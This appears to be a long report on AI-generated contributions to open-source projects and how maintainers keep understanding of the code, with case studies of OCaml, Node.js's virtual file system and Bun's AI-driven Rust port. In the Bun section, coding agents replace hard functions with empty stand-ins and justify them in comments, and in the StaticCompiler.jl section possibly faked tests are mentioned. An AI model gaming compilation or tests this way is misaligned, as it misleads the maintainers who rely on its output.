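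The flagged PRs were mostly small, with a median of 37 changed lines, which take 6 to 11 minutes to read at the assumed rate. Only about one in twenty changed more than 1,575 lines, or roughly four to eight hours of reading. Almost 98% were closed without a merge, half of these within about six hours, and the median PR received one comment. Maintainers closed about nine in ten of the closed PRs, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. Slop of this kind threatens maintainers with frequent, short interruptions, unlike a 19,000-line feature, which one reviewer may have to study for weeks.

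Most of these PRs did little to spread knowledge in either direction. Maintainers most often gave no reason for rejecting them (439 cases), though 339 of those cases came from two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python tool Click. In 141 cases they cited a breach of the project's AI policy, in 122 the change made no sense to them, and in 117 they said only that it looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues think fatigue may explain the silence, but that some projects may also tell maintainers not to engage. A contributor who gets no explanation can't learn much from the rejection.

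The counts are a lower bound, because many projects may close slop without using the word. The same two projects account for about 42% of the flagged PRs, while the median affected project had between four and five. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of the term "AI slop". A more basic limit, for the question of oversight, is that the study could include only slop that a maintainer had recognized. Only 11 of the 1,786 PRs were merged. A plausible AI-written change that no reviewer questioned, and that nobody can now explain, wouldn't appear in the data.

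*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports higher figures from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the PRs they received were low-quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Respondents from these larger projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality. The estimates come from memory and include AI-generated code that may be good, so they don't show what share of PRs was slop.

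Survey respondents who used AI said it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. If contributors use the time they save to write twice as much, and each review takes 60% as long as before, total review time still goes up by about 20%. That increase is manageable, but the estimate leaves out the growing number of contributors, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. It also matters how reviewers save time. Three in four maintainers use AI to help vet submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for logic bugs. A summary may well be enough for a maintainer to reject a bad PR, but it gives them little to go on when they have to maintain code they've accepted.

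In 2025, Daniel Stenberg described curl as overwhelmed by AI slop in its security reports. By April 2026, Zorz notes, Stenberg said the slop reports had stopped and the project was getting more and more really good ones, almost all written with AI's help. Better tools may improve pull requests too, but somebody still has to learn the new code in a good AI-written pull request, whereas a security report concerns code that maintainers already have and can fix in their own way.

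### A refusal without a bug

Maintainers can protect their understanding of the code by refusing a large change before they have reviewed it. In November 2025, the developer Joel Reymont submitted a pull request of more than 13,000 lines to OCaml. It added debugging information in the DWARF format, which lets a debugger connect a compiled program to the lines and variables of its source code. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, Reymont wrote that Claude had produced most of the code, while OpenAI's Codex had reviewed it and written the last 10% or so.

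Reymont wrote none of the code himself but "carefully shepherded" the AI for several days. He said he wouldn't have known how to implement the feature before, but could follow and reason about the result. He also said people should address any issues to him. By this account, the pull request was AI-assisted coding rather than vibe coding in the strict sense.

Reviewers had reason to doubt that Reymont had read everything closely. Some of the new files named Mark Shinwell as an author. Shinwell works on OxCaml, a version of OCaml that already had DWARF support, and hadn't taken part in the PR. When someone asked about this, Reymont replied that the "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025). Although a wrong name doesn't affect how a compiler runs, this one was in plain sight, so it made his assurance about the other 13,000 lines harder to accept.

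Gabriel Scherer, an OCaml maintainer, closed the PR. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, Scherer mentioned the unclear copyright, the lack of earlier discussion of the design, the long-term maintenance burden and the parallel work in OxCaml. OCaml had been short of reviewers for years, and no maintainer was willing to take on this much work. At the assumed rate, reading the code once would have taken 33 to 65 hours. None of Scherer's reasons depended on finding a bug. Reymont reported that all the tests passed, and the feature may have worked well on his Mac.

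OCaml developers had tried to start the discussion earlier. In *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, where Reymont announced the plan, one person advised him to present the work to people who knew the compiler before spending more time on it. Another described the existing DWARF work, suggested he help with it, and offered a call. Reymont called his project an experiment to see how far he could push AI.

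Afterward, he argued that open-source projects want thorough discussion and agreement before anyone submits an implementation, and that this is incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI, which doesn't need that much input. He had a real grievance, because he had wanted to debug OCaml on his Mac and nobody had made that possible. He is also right that the agent could do without the discussion, but the maintainers needed it because it's much easier for them to learn and influence a design before 13,000 lines of code depend on it.

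The same developer, Reymont, had offered 22,000 lines to StaticCompiler.jl, a package for the programming language Julia. In the thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, another package developer said he would refuse a PR of that size because he couldn't review it and would no longer be able to maintain his package. Reymont answered that some features, such as DWARF support, can't be added piece by piece. He also conceded that he had forgotten to ask the AI whether it had faked any tests or taken shortcuts. The maintainer of StaticCompiler.jl closed the PR as slop and invited Reymont to send separate, smaller PRs, but only after reading and understanding them.

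### Maintainers who say AI helps

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that he at first found fundamentally wrong vibe-coded patches in other people's copies of his project. One person had apparently run an agent on all of SwiftTerm's open issues, and none of the fixes were worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes have started to land "in the right ballpark".

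One maintainer is grateful for the detailed pull requests that users now send. They used to send complaints, which he might get around to if he had a free evening. Even if the code needs work, a pull request shows that someone ran into a real problem and cared enough to look for a solution. Before he reads a patch line by line, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they routinely find architectural flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. If the contributor disappears, he can clean up the patch himself.

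De Icaza and Lamb disagree about contributors who paste review comments into a chatbot. Lamb sees no value in passing messages to somebody else's AI. De Icaza finds such contributors infuriating when they try to overrule him, but he also sees them as people he can coach. The difference may be mostly one of scale, since de Icaza acknowledges that this kind of review is hard to extend to projects whose few core maintainers are already overloaded. They agree that the most useful signal is who a PR comes from. Lamb gives first priority to PRs from actual users, and de Icaza values PRs because they come from people with a real problem.

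SwiftTerm is good evidence that AI-written patches can help a maintainer who already understands the code. Its maintainer can judge the AI reviewers' comments and decide what belongs in the library. But he also runs the reviewers on his own changes, because he finds it impossible to remember every rule that the seven-year-old codebase depends on. As with Dumpleton's libraries, it is unclear how a successor would learn those rules.

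Ben Balter used agents to revive WP Document Revisions, a plugin he started in 2011 that adds document management to the publishing platform WordPress. It runs on more than 2,000 sites, and the UK Ministry of Justice uses it for its intranet. Balter made seven commits (saved sets of changes) in 2023 and four in 2024, and the plugin once went 14 months without a release. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) reports 756 commits in 2026 up to early November, 478 of them by his agents. He typed none of that code but says he carefully read every diff.

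That comes to about eleven agent commits a week, which one person can plausibly read if they are small. Balter could keep up partly because he could give his agents less to do when he was busy, whereas Lamb can't tell strangers' agents to wait until he has caught up. Balter also knew the plugin's purpose and history, and a volunteer named Neil James had kept it going for years and contributed 138 commits in 2026. So the project had two people who could tell whether a change made sense. Without AI-written code, a plugin in this position would probably have received fewer fixes rather than more careful ones.

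Reading every diff gets harder as pull requests arrive faster. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes AI-assisted maintenance on CPAN, the main archive of Perl software. Under the policy it presents, a human maintainer reviews every pull request before the merge and treats an AI's draft like a junior contributor's first attempt. If one person reviewed all 575 in eight-hour days without a day off, each would get about 17 minutes, enough to read 60 to 120 lines. That is enough for routine fixes, many of which may have been smaller, but it leaves no time to investigate an unusual change.

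### Practices for keeping and rebuilding understanding

Practitioners have proposed many ways to keep developers informed about AI-written code. Tavantzis and colleagues collected these proposals from their 76 sources, which include 58 practitioner articles, 11 articles by companies or vendors and five preprints. Six of the proposals could fit into a project's normal work:

| Practice | What developers do | Support so far |
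|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Generate no more than they can review in one sitting | Advice and individual cases |
| Explanation before merge | Have the author say what the change does, how it can fail and why they chose this approach | Advice and individual cases |
| Recorded reasons | Write down the purpose, trade-offs and assumptions | Advice |
| AI quizzes | Have an agent ask questions and block the commit until they can explain the code | Advice and personal experience |
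| Walkthroughs | Go through AI-heavy changes together at regular intervals | Advice |
| Refactoring sessions | Restructure generated code in order to learn it | Advice and indirect experimental evidence |

Tavantzis and colleagues didn't test any of these practices, and they call for research on how well the practices work in real settings. The five experiments on comprehension compared tools and didn't test the practices either. The practices are sensible, but a project that adopts one should treat it as an experiment.

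Splitting a large change into small PRs doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. If a contributor splits 19,000 lines into 95 PRs of 200 lines, reviewers still need 48 to 95 hours, but they can object to the design after the third PR instead of after the last. Splitting can also hide a bad design. At DataFusion, different contributors submitted a series of patches that each added a special case to handle particular nested queries, but also introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began working on a general design.

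Some of the best practical support for asking authors for explanations also comes from DataFusion. Lamb asked one author to actually read the long comments in a PR and rewrite them in the author's own words. After a few rounds, the PR had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another PR shrank from more than 1,200 lines of changes to 191 after Lamb insisted on tests that people could easily understand. At the assumed rate, the next maintainer can read that version in half an hour to an hour instead of three to six hours. Lamb chose these examples to show that the method works, and he spent several rounds of review on each, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

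An author can also have an AI write the explanation, as many of Lamb's contributors seem to do. A live conversation would make this harder, as would asking the author to predict what happens if part of the code changes. Tavantzis and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing explanation as a gap to close before the merge rather than a reason to reject the PR. That is good advice for colleagues on a team, but a volunteer with 500 open PRs can't tutor every stranger who submits one and will have to reject some PRs.

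Recorded reasons would have explained the web server's cache. Some practitioners suggest extracting decisions from the developer's conversation with the agent, which would take little effort. But the excessive comments that Lamb had to trim show that a lot of text can make the reasons hard to find. Tavantzis and colleagues also leave open whether access to the reasons helps developers understand and change AI-generated code. One of their sources proposes tracking the share of a system's rules whose rationale nobody knows. A project could measure this share without testing anyone, though researchers would need to check whether it predicts how well people can modify the code.

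Quizzes work best for people who want to learn. A contributor who only wants to pass can have an agent answer the questions. Maintainers have less reason to cheat on a quiz about their own project, as long as nobody uses the scores against them. One source says teams shouldn't track or report individual scores, and Tavantzis and colleagues warn that developers might hide what they don't understand if teams do. An agent that writes the quiz from the finished code may also have no record of why the code was written that way.

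Walkthroughs suit companies better than volunteer projects, which can't require anyone to attend. Another source recommends a quarterly audit, which may be more practical. Someone lists the files that change most often, checks which of them AI wrote, and finds out whether two developers can explain each one. The audit needs only two people per file and shows maintainers where to start, though it doesn't spread knowledge by itself.

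One source argues that refactoring forces developers to engage with the code because "you can't improve something you don't understand". This is true only if people refactor the code themselves, since an agent can restructure code that nobody on the team understands. Other practitioners suggest that two developers retype a complicated generated algorithm together and discuss it, or that an agent make suggestions while the developer types. In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, students who had to write most of their own code understood it better, which lends these ideas some support. But those students also had to decide what to write, and retyping an agent's decisions may teach less.

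Maintainers should also hold such sessions soon after the merge, while the author is still around to answer questions.

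## Node.js: a 19,000-line feature written with AI

Matteo Collina, a member of the Node.js Technical Steering Committee (TSC), started building a very large feature, a virtual file system, over Christmas 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He submitted it on January 22, 2026, as pull request 61478, *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026), and the other maintainers had months to question him about it.

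### What the feature does

A Node.js program reads and writes files through a built-in module called `fs`, which normally passes each request to the operating system. With a virtual file system (VFS), a program can keep a tree of files in memory and mount it, which means giving it a path such as `/virtual`. Requests for anything under that path go to memory, and all others still go to the disk. The program's libraries don't need to be changed for this to work.

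*Why Node.js needs a virtual file system*, Collina's post on the blog of Platformatic, the company he co-founded, lists four uses for the feature. Developers could pack an application and its assets into a single executable, run tests without leaving files behind, confine each customer of a shared server to one directory, and load code that an AI agent has just generated. Older libraries could imitate `fs`, but Node.js loads program modules through separate code that bypassed them. A working group had collected requirements for four years, but nobody had built the feature.

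Collina says he used AI because the job was too big. To catch every request, he had to add more than 164 interception points to existing Node.js functions, which he calls extremely laborious by hand. These also make the feature harder for other developers to ignore than a separate module would be. Under his design, anyone who adds a function to `fs` and wants it to work with virtual files has to add a matching hook in the VFS code.

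Published figures for the size of the PR vary. Platformatic's post gives almost 14,000 lines in 66 files. On March 18, Collina put it at almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files, and InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* reports 19,000 lines in 100 files. The PR probably grew during review. On March 23, Collina counted 21,717 lines, including both new and deleted lines. About 52% of the lines he counted were tests, 43% code and 6% documentation.

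### What Collina left to the AI

Collina says he gave Claude Code the tedious parts. Many `fs` functions come in three forms, for example, and the AI wrote all of them, along with tests and documentation. He designed the architecture and the programming interface himself and says he reviewed every line. In *The DCO Debate* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, he says he also fixed problems the AI introduced and understands what every part of the code does and why.

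If so, this was AI-assisted coding, not vibe coding in the strict sense. The evidence is mostly Collina's word, but his exchanges with reviewers support it, because they would have been hard to keep up if he had never read the code. For example, Tobias Nießen asked why the VFS should intercept `chdir()`, the function that changes a program's working directory. Collina answered that he wanted to run whole applications inside worker threads, and that some of their dependencies call that function. Nießen understood the motive but still disliked the idea, because any program the application started would inherit the real directory, not the virtual one.

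A less reassuring exchange concerned file descriptors, the numbers an operating system uses to identify open files. Virtual files need them too, and the VFS numbered its files from 10,000, with a comment in the code that this would avoid conflicts with real files. In late March, a developer with the username e-dant objected that Linux readily assigns higher numbers. On a server with more than 10,000 open files, a program might have asked for a real file and got a virtual one.

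e-dant couldn't see why anyone had chosen 10,000. One Node.js member guessed that Claude had noticed the default limit on macOS "and ran with it". Collina replied that it was the limit on his own Linux machine. His answer doesn't settle whether he or Claude picked the number, and one developer's limit is a poor basis for software that runs on so many other machines. He offered to try negative numbers, an earlier idea of the reviewer James Snell's, but arcanis, who works on the package manager Yarn, warned that some software treats a negative number as an error. Yarn had long used numbers above a billion for this purpose, and Collina adopted its method.

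This is a real case similar to the odd sorting in the invented cache, except that somebody asked about it before the merge and the author was there to answer. Snell and another reviewer, Paolo Insogna, had already approved the PR by then. e-dant had opened the file only because of a note in the PR's description, where Collina had written a long guide to the code. The guide helped expose the mistake, but on July 6, months after the fix, it still listed 10,000 as the starting number.

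### The petition and the certificate

In March, Fedor Indutny, a longtime Node.js contributor, started the petition *No AI code in Node.js Core* to ask the Technical Steering Committee to vote no on the question "Is AI-assisted development allowed?" and to reject LLM-generated rewrites of Node.js internals. By August, 167 people had signed on Change.org, and others could sign on GitHub.

Much of the dispute concerned the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that every Node.js contributor agrees to. Contributors certify that they created all or part of the work and have the right to submit it, that they based it on earlier work whose license allows this, or that they are passing on, unchanged, work that someone else certified in one of these ways. They also agree that the project will keep a public record of the contribution.

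The objection is that nobody can certify this for AI-generated code. Models learned from code under many licenses and sometimes reproduce parts of it, so a contributor may submit someone else's work without knowing. Collina reports an analogy from the debate, that `cp` is also just a tool, but copying files with `cp -rf` doesn't remove their license.

Collina answers that the certificate has always placed responsibility on the person who signs, however they produced the code. He cites an analysis in which Red Hat points out that companies once feared contributors would slip in other people's code under unclear terms, but this mostly didn't happen. Robin Ginn, executive director of the OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js, consulted lawyers and wrote, as quoted by a Hacker News commenter, that "the foundation is fine with the DCO on AI-assisted contributions". The foundation's *AI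 Coding Assistants Policy* now holds submitters responsible for their code however much AI they use.

This settles the matter for Node.js in practice, though it doesn't show where a given line came from. It also has little to do with oversight, because the certificate concerns the right to submit code and none of its clauses requires the contributor to understand that code. Someone could vibe code a feature and still satisfy the certificate.

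The petition calls the legal question a small part of the issue. It argues that LLMs hinder learning, so accepting lower-quality code while new contributors are joining could reduce understanding of the Node.js core and put the project's future at risk. The experiments on comprehension give this some support, but they apply more to those newcomers than to Collina, who knew Node.js well before he used an agent. The petition also demands that reviewers be able to reproduce generated code without paying for an AI subscription. But even a reviewer with a subscription would probably get different code from the same prompts, and reviewers can read and run the submitted code for free.

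In a Hacker News thread, a former member of the Node.js security team made what may be the best argument against the PR. The commenter said that projects rarely accept very large contributions from newcomers, and that the title of core contributor exists to signal "I put effort into this code, stand by it" and respect for reviewers' time. That is why, the commenter argued, reviewers can trust a core contributor with a big change. The commenter thought that such a large, mostly machine-generated PR undermined this trust, and expected to find hidden problems throughout the code.

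Collina stood by the code and evidently put a lot of work into it. But reviewers could see only the result, which would take weeks to read full-time, and they had to take his word for how closely he had checked it. Reviewers learn less about code by relying on a colleague's reputation than by checking it themselves.

### Was the problem AI or size?

Many people who disliked the PR had no objection to AI. Node Weekly (2026) summed up the Reddit discussion as largely in favor of AI but against PRs of more than 10,000 lines. Springer, in *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, calls a ban on AI unrealistic because developers already use it and maintainers can hardly check where code came from. Syrus Akbary, who works on a competing way to run Node.js programs, predicted that a ban would decimate the project by slowing it down.

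Collina had argued that he couldn't sensibly split the PR because reviewers mainly needed to judge whether the VFS fit into the rest of Node.js. He thought it was extremely hard to separate this integration from the VFS's use without a lot of rework. A commenter in another Hacker News thread agreed that the feature required a PR of that size.

On May 6, he split it anyway. A smaller PR contained the VFS without the interception points, so programs could use it directly but not through `fs`. It still had 32 commits, and Collina (2026) had raised test coverage to at least 95% of the lines in every file. Maintainers merged it by May 23, according to the changelog *Major crypto, streams, and new VFS work* (2026). A second change connecting the VFS to `fs` followed within a week.

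So the feature could be split, at least after three months of argument over the complete version. Collina may have been right that he needed to build the whole feature to find out whether the design worked. With agents, it takes much less work to build everything first and then submit it in pieces.

### What review changed

On the day Collina opened the PR, Joyee Cheung noted that its design seemed to have largely overlooked the documented requirements that users had given the working group four years earlier. Collina calls Cheung the most thorough reviewer and says her feedback made the code significantly better.

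Cheung also pressed him on the security of mounting, as did Stephen Belanger. In the original design, a program could mount a VFS at almost any path, including over real files. A library that read `/etc/config.json` might get a virtual file without knowing it. According to the current documentation, Node.js' *Virtual File System*, Node.js now chooses a path where no real file can exist, such as `/dev/null/vfs/0`, so virtual files can't hide real ones.

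The documentation also warns that the VFS is not a sandbox and that nobody should rely on it to run untrusted code. Platformatic's post had listed confining customers to their own directories among the main reasons to want a VFS, and had described one component of the company's package as sandboxed file access. Developers who had read only the post could easily have relied on the VFS for isolation it doesn't provide.

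When the original PR seemed close to merging, Snell posted a long list of its problems in the Node.js issue tracker. The most serious was that the VFS handled requests before Node.js checked its permission model, which restricts what a program may access. Snell rated this critical but marked it for follow-up, along with correctness bugs, trouble with Windows paths and gaps in the tests. It's a little alarming that a feature, even an experimental one, could get so close to a merge with a critical problem unresolved. The list also shows that at least one reviewer had checked much more than whether the tests passed.

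These are signs that oversight was working. Reviewers predicted what the feature would do to other programs, and the part that worried them most was changed. This took months of work by several experienced people, which Node.js can't repeat for every large feature that an agent makes possible.

### One rule for size and another for AI

Node.js responded to the size problem with a policy titled *Large pull requests*. It covers PRs with more than 5,000 lines of net change and any PR that adds a new subsystem, with exceptions for routine work such as automated updates. Contributors who aren't already collaborators may open one only if a collaborator agrees to champion it. The author must explain the motivation, the architecture and the alternatives, and provide a guide for reviewers. Two TSC members must approve the PR.

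Collina approved a revision that replaced a required design document with a detailed PR description. A description takes less work and reviewers will see it, but the outdated number in his own guide shows how it can fall behind the code. The rule also says that reviewers should concentrate on the main code because tests carry less risk. That makes sense when a person wrote the tests with the intended behavior in mind, but less so when an agent wrote both the code and the tests.

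RafaelGSS (2026) proposed a draft policy on AI on March 4, after a Technical Steering Committee meeting. Contributors would have to check new tests against the intended behavior, independently of the code, and be ready to explain any change in detail. According to Node.js' *AI use policy and guidelines*, a pull request with AI-generated code that its contributor hasn't personally understood, tested and verified "will likely be closed without review".

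Indutny objected to the draft on licensing grounds. Cheung put the question on the TSC's agenda and invited him to present his case, and Collina proposed a vote on April 1. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) covers the project's London summit that month, where contributors also discussed AI. Indutny hadn't replied for two weeks, so under a procedural rule the TSC considered his objection dismissed, according to the Node.js meeting notes. RafaelGSS removed it on May 29, when the first part of the VFS was already in the main branch. The draft was still open on July 6, and Cheung was asking for wording that would apply to any tool and say what people must do themselves.

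The AI draft requires contributors to understand a change well enough to maintain it, but neither it nor the rule on large PRs requires the same of the people who approve the change. The rule on large PRs encourages reviewers to divide the work, so each of them may understand only part of the change.

### Who else understands it

The VFS reached users on June 24, in version 26.4.0. Ten minor versions later, it is still experimental, and users have to turn it on with the flag `--experimental-vfs`. This lets maintainers change the design without breaking many programs. But since probably few important systems depend on the VFS, a lack of serious bug reports would be weak evidence that the code is sound. The flag also doesn't isolate the feature completely. Collina pointed out during review that Node.js would still run the riskiest parts, the interception points, with the feature turned off.

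du Hamel (2026), in *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)*, credits Collina with both of the VFS changes in that release. The module has since gained support for ZIP archives, a way to combine several file trees, and a way for developers to register their own storage. The documentation doesn't name the authors of these additions. If several people wrote them, knowledge of the feature has begun to spread. If Collina and his agent wrote them all, he is still the only person who has worked on most of it. Even a list of authors would be a rough guide, because a maintainer can change code through an agent without learning much about it.

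Collina thanked eight reviewers, but they hadn't all reviewed the same things. Richard Lau and Tierney Cyren commented on the structure of the documentation, and Aviv Keller found places to simplify the code. Judging by what they questioned, Cheung and Snell are the most likely to be able to explain the design without Collina. Two such reviewers would be a respectable result for any new subsystem, and many human-written ones have probably had fewer.

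Collina suggests four questions for contributors who use AI, the last of which is "Can you maintain this code a year from now?" He may well be able to maintain the VFS, but the project would learn more by asking Cheung or Snell the same question, and by having one of them plan a change to the VFS while Collina is away.

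## Bun: a whole codebase rewritten by AI in eleven days

Bun is a competitor to Node.js that also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for the browser. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 and wrote the first version by himself in the programming language Zig within a year. In May 2026, he had Claude translate the whole codebase into Rust. The change added about a million lines, over fifty times as many as Node.js's virtual file system, and Sumner merged it after eleven days.

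*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Sumner's own account of the work, begins by disclosing that he works for Anthropic, which makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, largely because Claude Code runs on it. The company has a strong reason to want Bun to work, since a crash in Bun can crash Claude Code, but it also has a strong reason to want the rewrite to look good.

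### Why Bun left Zig

A program borrows memory while it runs and has to return each piece exactly once. If it doesn't return a piece, it leaks memory and keeps growing. If it uses a piece after returning it, or returns it twice, it may crash or open a security hole. JavaScript programmers rarely have to think about this because a garbage collector frees unused memory, but Zig programmers write the cleanup themselves. Bun's developers had to make the two systems work together. In one bug on Sumner's list, a program could give Bun data to send over the network and then take it away before Bun had sent it.

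Zig programmers have to add a cleanup line wherever one is needed, while Rust programmers can define the cleanup once for each type of data and the compiler inserts it wherever the data goes out of use. Rust's compiler also rejects most code that could use memory after it has been released, except in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for preventing such errors. Sumner writes that he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes. He doesn't blame Zig, and says other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs.

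Bun had also clashed with Zig's ban on AI-written contributions. The team maintained its own modified copy of the Zig compiler, and in April it announced a change that made Bun compile four times faster. It said it wasn't offering the change to Zig because of the "strict ban on LLM-authored contributions" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A Zig developer replied in the forum thread *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times* that the change had a technical problem unrelated to AI. Bun's version analyzed code in parallel without the language changes Zig was making to support this, so compilation could fail at random. The reply is a good example of oversight because the developer could explain why a change that seemed to work didn't fit the compiler's design.

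A Russian news item, *Bun 1.4* (2026), lists the quarrel over AI among the reasons for the rewrite. Sumner's account doesn't mention the quarrel, and the memory errors may have been reason enough. But the ban probably made Zig less attractive to a team that used AI so heavily.

### How the port worked

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the old structure, so that the result would look as if a program had converted the Zig code mechanically. He wanted Bun to behave as before and the team to be able to maintain it afterward. The work went as follows:

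1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts its length at 600 lines. One rule told agents to keep Bun's own callbacks instead of using Rust's built-in style for asynchronous code.
2. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure. They recorded in a table how long each piece of memory had to stay valid, which the Rust version had to spell out. Two more agents checked each entry, and Sumner read over the guide and the table himself.
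3. In a trial on three files, one agent translated each file, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections.
4. Agents then did the same for all 1,448 Zig files. Within two minutes, they were undoing each other's work with Git commands, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. He ended up with four copies of the repository and 16 agents in each. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
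5. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and agents fixed them one package at a time.
6. Agents worked through the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and on May 14 the suite passed on all six platforms.

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the merge added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner estimates that the work up to the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He also estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the rewrite by hand, with other development on Bun stopped, and says the team would never have done that.

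When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and let them redo the work. For example, when he told agents to get everything to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner noticed because he was reading the agents' output, as he did for most of the eleven days. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem was gone a few hours later.

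People outside the company had little chance to learn about the change or influence it. According to heise's *AI Porting*, Sumner wrote on May 5 that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He merged the code nine days later. The maintainers of Node.js, by contrast, had months to question a much smaller feature.

### AI reviewing AI-written code

Sumner's reviewers were copies of Claude in separate sessions. He thinks an AI, like a human author, is biased toward accepting its own code, so he never let one session both write and review code. He told the reviewers to assume that the code was wrong and gave them none of the author's reasoning.

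In one of the bugs they caught, the new code called a library to close a connection between two programs. The library does this a moment later and frees the memory when it is done. But Rust's automatic cleanup had already freed that memory by then, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, and a tired human reviewer could easily have approved it.

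However, two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, more so than two people who have made different mistakes in their careers. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust version. In one, an agent filled in 64 for a block size that should have been 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A code comment marked the number as a placeholder to be replaced in a later phase, but the bug still reached users who tried the unreleased version.

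The AI reviewers did the defect-finding part of code review, apparently rather well, but they didn't pass on any knowledge of the code to the maintainers. In *Slopcoding at 90k GitHub Stars*, nlsmdn cites a reader's observation that GitHub listed only two bots as reviewers of the pull request.

Sumner himself checked that the agents were catching differences between the two versions, and he read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. But even if he had spent all 264 hours of those eleven days reading, at the 200 to 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, he would have read at most about a tenth of the new lines. So most of the code must have been merged without anyone reading it, unless colleagues did far more than his account suggests.

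The port resembles vibe coding in that nobody read every line of the code, but it differs in nearly every other respect. Sumner planned it carefully, tested it on a small scale first, watched it constantly and had an argument for why nobody needed to read every line.

### Does knowledge of the Zig version carry over?

Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands a mechanical translation of it. His example is a function that decides whether two things in a JavaScript file may share a name. Both versions make the same checks in the same order, and a maintainer who knew the old one would find the new one familiar.

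Even the comments are the same. In one, somebody noted that TypeScript allows imports to clash with other names and guessed at the reason: "Presumably this is because the imports may be type-only". That guess is now in the Rust code. A faithful port preserves both the written reasons for the code and the gaps in them, so it neither increases nor reduces a project's intent debt.

Most of a program's theory, in Naur's sense, should survive such a move, because the program's purpose and design stay the same. If the invented web server had moved to Rust this way, its cache would still remove the longest addresses first, and anyone who remembered why would still be right. Sumner wrote Bun's first version by hand, and his knowledge of its design still applied after May 14, so critics who say that nobody knows Bun's code now are exaggerating.

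But the same text can mean different things in the two languages. Developers use assertions to check that something is true while a program runs. In Zig, the code inside an assertion always ran. The agents chose Rust's `debug_assert!`, which is left out of release builds, the versions that users receive, along with any code inside it. One such assertion contained a step that Bun needed to update a web page while a developer edits it, so the step worked in the developers' own builds but was missing from the release builds. The Rust line would have looked correct to someone who knew the Zig code well.

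The memory bugs that outsiders found have the same cause. According to nlsmdn, someone reported within a day of the merge that the code failed basic checks by Miri, a tool that looks for memory errors in Rust. A simple function was reading memory that the program had already released. Agents had copied patterns that are valid in Zig but break Rust's rules. Knowing the Zig version helps a maintainer explain what this code is for, but not judge whether it is correct Rust.

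The agents also split the Zig code, which had been a single unit, into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. This required moving code that had circular dependencies. The table of memory lifetimes was also new. Zig developers had kept such rules in their heads or worked them out each time, so the table may have improved the written record if it is accurate and people read it.

How much knowledge could carry over also depends on how much the maintainers had before the port. Sumner wrote in an August post that six months earlier, most of Bun's pull requests had come from people prompting Claude. AI was therefore already writing part of the Zig code, and the maintainers may have known those parts less well than the ones Sumner wrote in 2021. He says the new code feels very similar to the old for him and the team. His account is useful, but he did the rewrite himself, and he doesn't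 describe anyone else trying to change the Rust code without Claude.

Bun began as Sumner's line-by-line translation of esbuild, a tool for bundling JavaScript, from Go to Zig. He did it by hand, which is probably how he came to know that part of Bun so well. Nobody learned the code this way during the Rust port. A commenter quoted by nlsmdn wanted the team to replace one component at a time, as the developers of the fish shell had done when they moved to Rust. Sumner rejected gradual replacement because it requires a lot of temporary code. It would also have been slower, but people would have had time to learn each part before the next one arrived.

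A port comes closer than most AI-written code to meeting the conditions for treating an AI like a compiler, because the Zig code had a fixed meaning and the tests checked much of it. The comparison no longer holds after the merge, because developers now have to work on the Rust code. Sumner also plans to make the Rust code look less like Zig over time, so the resemblance his argument depends on will fade.

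### Andrew Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). Much of the post is about Sumner as a person and an employer, which has no bearing on whether anyone understands Bun's code. Kelley calls him a bad manager, citing people who had worked or interviewed at his company, and criticizes him for expecting long hours and taking venture capital. Kelley also says he has no personal criticisms of Sumner, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post.

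Kelley isn't neutral either. Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation, and Kelley had long considered Bun an embarrassing advertisement for the language. He says he was delighted when Bun left Zig.

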